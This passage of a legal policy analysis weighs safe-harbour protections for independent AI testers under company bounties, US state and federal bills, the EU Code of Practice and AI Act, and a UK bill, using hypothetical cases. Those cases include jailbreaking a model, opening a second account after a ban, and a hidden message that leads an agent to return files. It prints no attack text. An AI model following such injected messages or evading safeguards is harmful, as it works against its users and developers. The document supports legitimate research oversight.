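Longpre and colleagues reply that developers can tell researchers from attackers with the help of independent bodies, either before the test or on appeal. That seems right for researchers who register in advance, because their traffic comes from a known key and their plan is on file. A developer should be free to suspend anyone else's account before investigating, as long as it answers an appeal within days. It could require vetting for tests on the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons. Bias audits don't need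 any of these measures, because a criminal gains nothing by pretending to run one.

Developers may overlook that strict enforcement, like a new criminal offence, would mostly stop testing by people who would have reported what they found.

### Cases B, C and D

The 2024 proposal was written to cover tests like the jailbreak from a valid account in Case B. HackerOne's wording would also give the researcher permission, a waiver of the terms and a promise that the developer would not sue, but only if the developer has adopted it. With Anthropic, the researcher has no protection outside the vetted bounty, and with OpenAI they would need to confirm that the 2024 promise still holds. In the United States, permission would mostly protect the researcher from a contract claim, since the jailbreak is probably legal under the CFAA. Permission would make more difference in Britain, where the criminal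 risk is higher.

In Case C, the developer has closed the researcher's account. Under a technical safe harbour, the researcher would appeal and, if the work was in good faith, get the account back, so they would not need a second one. A legal safe harbour alone is much less useful here. The researcher could point to the developer's general invitation to test, but the developer has since refused this researcher specifically, and a court would probably give more weight to the refusal. OpenAI's safety bounty does cover ways to evade a ban. That might protect someone who demonstrates and reports a flaw in the ban system, but not someone who uses the flaw to carry on jailbreaking.

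OpenAI's safety bounty closely fits the test mailbox in Case D. If the hidden message makes the agent send back the invented files in 10 of 20 attempts, the result meets the bounty's threshold. If it works only 3 times, the flaw would not qualify under that bounty category, though it may still be serious because an attacker can send many messages. In either case, the researcher should get written confirmation that the testing is allowed.

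None of these safe harbours protects a researcher who sends the message to a stranger. OpenAI's 2024 rules limited testers to their own accounts, Anthropic forbids attacks on other people's accounts, and the 2024 proposal rules out deliberately accessing other people's data.

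## Legal protection for AI testing: laws and proposals

A company can usually withdraw its safe harbour, and the Justice Department can withdraw its charging policy on good-faith research. A statute gives firmer protection. Defendants can rely on it in court even if the prosecutor and the developer both object. If Congress later repealed it, the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws should still protect researchers from prosecution for tests they had already run. A federal statute could also override state hacking laws and block private lawsuits.

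A law can also bind companies that refuse to protect researchers. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, that several companies had said they would not change their policies until the government made them. The memo doesn't name the companies, and all three were campaigning for a law. But companies have since been slow to adopt HackerOne's voluntary wording, which is consistent with the memo's account.

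### State AI laws

None of the state bills that disclose.io reviewed in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* contains a safe harbour for good-faith research. They require large developers to take measures such as publishing safety plans, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. New York's law and the Massachusetts bill apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

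The bills matter to researchers mainly because of how they describe the cyberattacks that developers must guard against. Michigan's HB 4668 refers to an attack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", which does not distinguish a criminal from a security specialist whom a hospital has hired to test its network. The laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut are narrower, covering attacks that a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. That definition clearly excludes a specialist who directs each step, but it may include one who leaves an AI agent scanning a client's systems overnight.

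Connecticut's law deals with this problem best. It treats access as a cyberattack only if the access is "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and impairs the integrity or availability of data or a system (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026). The overnight scan is therefore not a cyberattack if the hospital has agreed to it, even if it crashes a server. The definition helps the specialist only indirectly, by limiting what the developer has to plan for. The developer may still refuse the specialist's requests or close the account.

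Even the broadest of these definitions covers only disasters. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a catastrophic risk in Connecticut must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Ordinary security tests fall far below that threshold. Developers would cause the indirect harm that disclose.io expects by restricting any ability that could in theory contribute to such a disaster. A developer cannot tell from one request to analyse a network scan whether the user is a hired tester or is planning to shut down a power grid. It loses little by refusing a legitimate tester, but if it helps an attacker, it may have to explain to a regulator why its safety plan failed.

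This seems plausible, but disclose.io calls it an inference and acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed. The change would also mainly affect people who use a model to test something else. A researcher who jailbreaks the model itself would be affected if the developer monitored security-related prompts more closely, or if the study used a second model to write the attacks.

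Some provisions help people who study models. Under Connecticut's law, a model's deception of its developer is not a reportable incident if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and California's law has a similar exception. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office. But most of the incidents the law lists involve death or injury, so a researcher who found a jailbreak and harmed nobody would usually have nothing to report. The law's whistleblower protection covers certain employees of the developer but not outside testers.

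Connecticut's law includes a programme called a safe harbour, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes as a voluntary scheme in which users of AI apply to the state's consumer protection department for approval. The law also requires officials to plan a regulatory sandbox, which would let businesses test innovative products under reduced legal requirements, according to Hunton, another law firm. Neither scheme appears to be meant for outsiders who test someone else's model.

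A separate Connecticut bill would have given immunity to good-faith researchers who look for flaws in the state's computer systems. The last action listed on BillTrack50 is a public hearing on March 10, 2026. This is the easiest kind of safe harbour for a legislature to grant, because the state gives up only its own right to complain.

Washington State has gone further in its general hacking law, which it rewrote in 2016. The law excludes "white hat security research" from its definition of access without authorisation, and defines that research in much the same terms as the Justice Department later used. Under the same law, breaking a website's terms of service does not by itself make access unauthorised. This rule would help the researcher in Case B, who jailbreaks a model from a valid account. But the law limits only prosecutions brought under it. Its research exception covers security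 flaws, so a researcher testing for bias would have to rely on the rule about terms of service.

### Proposals to Congress

Klyman and colleagues suggest attaching an AI safe harbour to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill about research on social media. The bill's 2023 version would have barred both civil claims and criminal liability against researchers and journalists who collected platform data for the public's benefit by certain methods, including automated collection and accounts created for research. Researchers would have had to protect users' privacy and avoid burdening the platform. Klyman and colleagues think the bill's safe harbour probably excludes services such as OpenAI's API, and want Congress to add them.

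Covering AI testing would take more than a wider definition of "platform" in the bill. Social media researchers mostly collect posts that other people wrote, while AI testers get the system to produce something new, sometimes by defeating a safeguard. A law that protected only data collection might cover the hiring audit in Case A but leave it unclear whether the jailbreak in Case B was protected. No version of the bill appears to have become law.

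The memo's other main proposal concerns bug bounties. In the defence budget law for 2024, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a bounty programme for foundation models that it was building into its work, but the programme covered only security vulnerabilities. Klyman and colleagues drafted an amendment that would add "unsafe model behaviors" and require Pentagon contracts to allow for participation in the programme, so that a supplier could not use its contract to keep testers out. Such a bounty could pay for useful research, but it would cover only models that the Pentagon uses, and the Pentagon would set the rules.

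Klyman and colleagues respond to the worry about dangerous findings by saying that safety testing creates no additional risk, since foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong, because an adversary might take months to find a jailbreak that a careless researcher posts online today. Their better argument is that a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules, so the careless researcher would not qualify.

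Stanford HAI also wants policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority, arguing that it would increase the number, diversity and independence of evaluations. Its brief gives little detail on what the law should contain, and the proposal it describes is for developers to adopt safe harbours themselves.

Two other federal bills would leave the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) unchanged. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report dangers at AI companies. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy or pay at least $1 million a day. Independent researchers would benefit from the second bill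 only if the department chose to involve them.

### Protection for auditors and its conditions

Auditors can face legal risk even when the developer has agreed to the audit. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper on outside inspections of the leading AI companies, gives the example of an auditor who publishes a critical report in good faith and is sued by the company after its share price falls. Audit firms usually have far less money than the companies they inspect. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that auditors may therefore turn down work on the riskiest systems, where an independent check would be most valuable.

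The paper recommends one set of protections for auditors and independent researchers. They would be safe from both legal claims and account suspensions if they tested under published rules, disclosed their findings responsibly, avoided taking or misusing sensitive information, and broke no other laws. They would have to show that they had met these conditions, and a court or other body could decide whether they had after a dispute arose.

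If "other laws" included the hacking statute, the last condition would cause the same problem as the similar rule in Anthropic's disclosure policy, because the access itself may be an offence. A statute could avoid this by stating that access within the safe harbour is not a breach.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns of a liability gap, in which nobody has to pay for harm. Suppose an auditor with legal immunity negligently approves a medical chatbot, the chatbot gives dangerous advice, and the developer persuades a court that it reasonably relied on the audit. The injured patient might be unable to recover damages from either of them. The gap is easier to avoid for independent researchers, because a safe harbour can block the developer's claims without blocking the public's. In Case D, the stranger whose real files a researcher takes should still be able to sue.

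### The EU's Code of Practice

The strongest written protection for outside evaluators is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models.

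Under that chapter, developers promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. This access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where it exists, the model's written reasoning. Models that are no riskier than ones already shown to be safe are exempt. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators for testing the models or publishing the results, whether legally or technically, including through lawsuits and account closures.

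Evaluators keep this protection if they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a significant danger to the public or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally may not delay publication by more than 30 working days after the developer learns of the findings. Anthropic's own disclosure policy for technical flaws sets no limit on the delay.

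The Code's main weakness for third-party research is that the developer chooses the evaluators. The developer must publish its selection criteria, but the promise against retaliation appears to cover only the people it has admitted. The researcher in Case B, who opened an ordinary account without asking anyone, would probably not qualify. The chapter also concentrates on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation, so most bias audits fall outside it. The Code is also voluntary, so a developer can leave it and show compliance with the AI Act in another way.

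### Testing that a developer cannot refuse

Governments have begun to give themselves the power to test models without the developer's consent. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies with the law, if the developer's documents do not settle this, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The Commission can demand access through an API or other means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses access up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

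An expert appointed by the European Commission doesn't need the developer's consent, because EU hacking law does not treat access as "without right" if the law permits it. Researchers cannot appoint themselves, but a university team that suspects that a model helps with cyberattacks can report its concerns to the Commission, which may or may not investigate.

The Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a right to data, but not a right to test systems. Researchers can apply to a national regulator if they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. If the regulator approves them, a very large platform or search engine must give them the internal data they need to study risks to the EU. A second rule gives researchers, including some outside universities, access to data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission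 fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data, partly through terms of service that banned automated collection. The fine shows that a law can override a company's terms when a regulator is willing to enforce it.

These rules apply only to services the Commission has formally designated, which must have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search function. Designation would let approved researchers request data such as records of how the search function handles medical questions. It wouldn't give them permission to jailbreak the model, and existing records cannot show how the model would respond to an attack nobody has tried.

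The British government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on October 19, 2026. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and later regulations will set the details after consultation with industry. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, order them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. A foreign developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model.

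Smith opposes the clause and worries that developers will delay releasing models in Britain. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 percent of releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Those figures predate the clause and do not isolate the effect of compulsory testing, but they are still a reason to keep the power narrow, since British researchers cannot test a model that is unavailable to them.

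The government already tests models through its AI Security Institute. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the institute's latest evaluations followed work with leading developers and the US government, which suggests that it still depends heavily on their cooperation. A legal power to test models would let it continue if a developer withdrew. The Computer Misuse Act would not prevent this, because other laws that authorise access take priority over it. Independent researchers would gain no protection unless the later regulations let the government use them as testers.

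### Design choices for Cases B and C

A legislator drafting a safe harbour must first decide who qualifies. If the law covers anyone who follows the rules, the researcher in Case B can start at once. If it covers only people whom a developer or regulator has approved, it may protect a professor but not a hobbyist running the same prompts. The researcher in Case C, whose account the developer has closed, would do worst if the developer chose who qualified.

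The list of protected acts matters most in Case C. A law that protects "testing an AI system" would cover the jailbreaks in both cases, but might not cover registering again under another email address. A prosecutor could then ignore the jailbreaks and charge the researcher over the new account. Protecting research accounts, as the 2023 social media bill would have done, prevents this but also makes it easier for a banned fraudster to return. A compromise would protect a second account only if the developer closed the first because of protected research and failed to answer an appeal within, say, 14 days.

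The law also has to set out what researchers must disclose, and when. If the researcher in Case B sends 5,000 jailbreak prompts over two months, a 24-hour reporting duty like Belgium's could produce hundreds of reports about the same weakness. A more sensible rule would require one report at the end of the study, and an immediate one for anything that could cause serious harm. In Case C the researcher has also hidden who they are. A developer cannot reasonably accept anonymous accounts from people it has banned, but a researcher who fears another ban has good reason not to give the developer their name. The researcher could instead register with a public body, which would later confirm to a court that the account was for research.

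When the evidence is weak, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. *Frontier AI Auditing* would put it on the researcher, which is fair in a dispute about money or an account, but in a criminal trial could lead to the conviction of an honest person who kept no log. Legislators could instead require the defendant only to produce some evidence of good faith, such as a dated plan or an email to the developer. The prosecutor would then have to disprove good faith beyond reasonable doubt. For the researcher in Case B, a saved set of prompts and a report would probably be enough. In Case C, the researcher would also have to explain the false details, and a record of an unanswered appeal would help a great deal.

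Legislators also have to choose what the protection does.

| Legal effect | Case B: jailbreak from a valid account | Case C: new account after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Defence to a criminal charge | Adds little in the United States and more in Britain; the developer can still sue or close the account | Could prevent a conviction, but only after a charge and perhaps a trial |
| Immunity from charges and lawsuits | Also blocks a contract claim; the developer can still close the account | Blocks both if the law protects research accounts |
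| Ban on retaliation | The developer may not close the account because of the research | The first ban would be unlawful, so the researcher could demand the account back |
| Right of access | The developer must allow the test | The researcher would not need a second account |

A defence is the easiest of these to pass, because the developer loses only the possibility of having the researcher convicted. It also does the least about account closures, which appear to obstruct AI research more often than prosecutions do. A right of access would do the most, but an official would need to approve each project because the developer would have to serve people it distrusts and bear some of the cost. A ban on retaliation lies between the two. The developer could still suspend an account that looked dangerous, but it would have to give reasons and restore the account once the researcher showed that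 the work met the conditions.

For Case B, combining immunity with a ban on retaliation would remove nearly all the risk that comes from the developer and the state. This combination would also make Case C rare. If a banned researcher lost their appeal because they had broken the rules, the ordinary hacking law should apply to any new account they opened.
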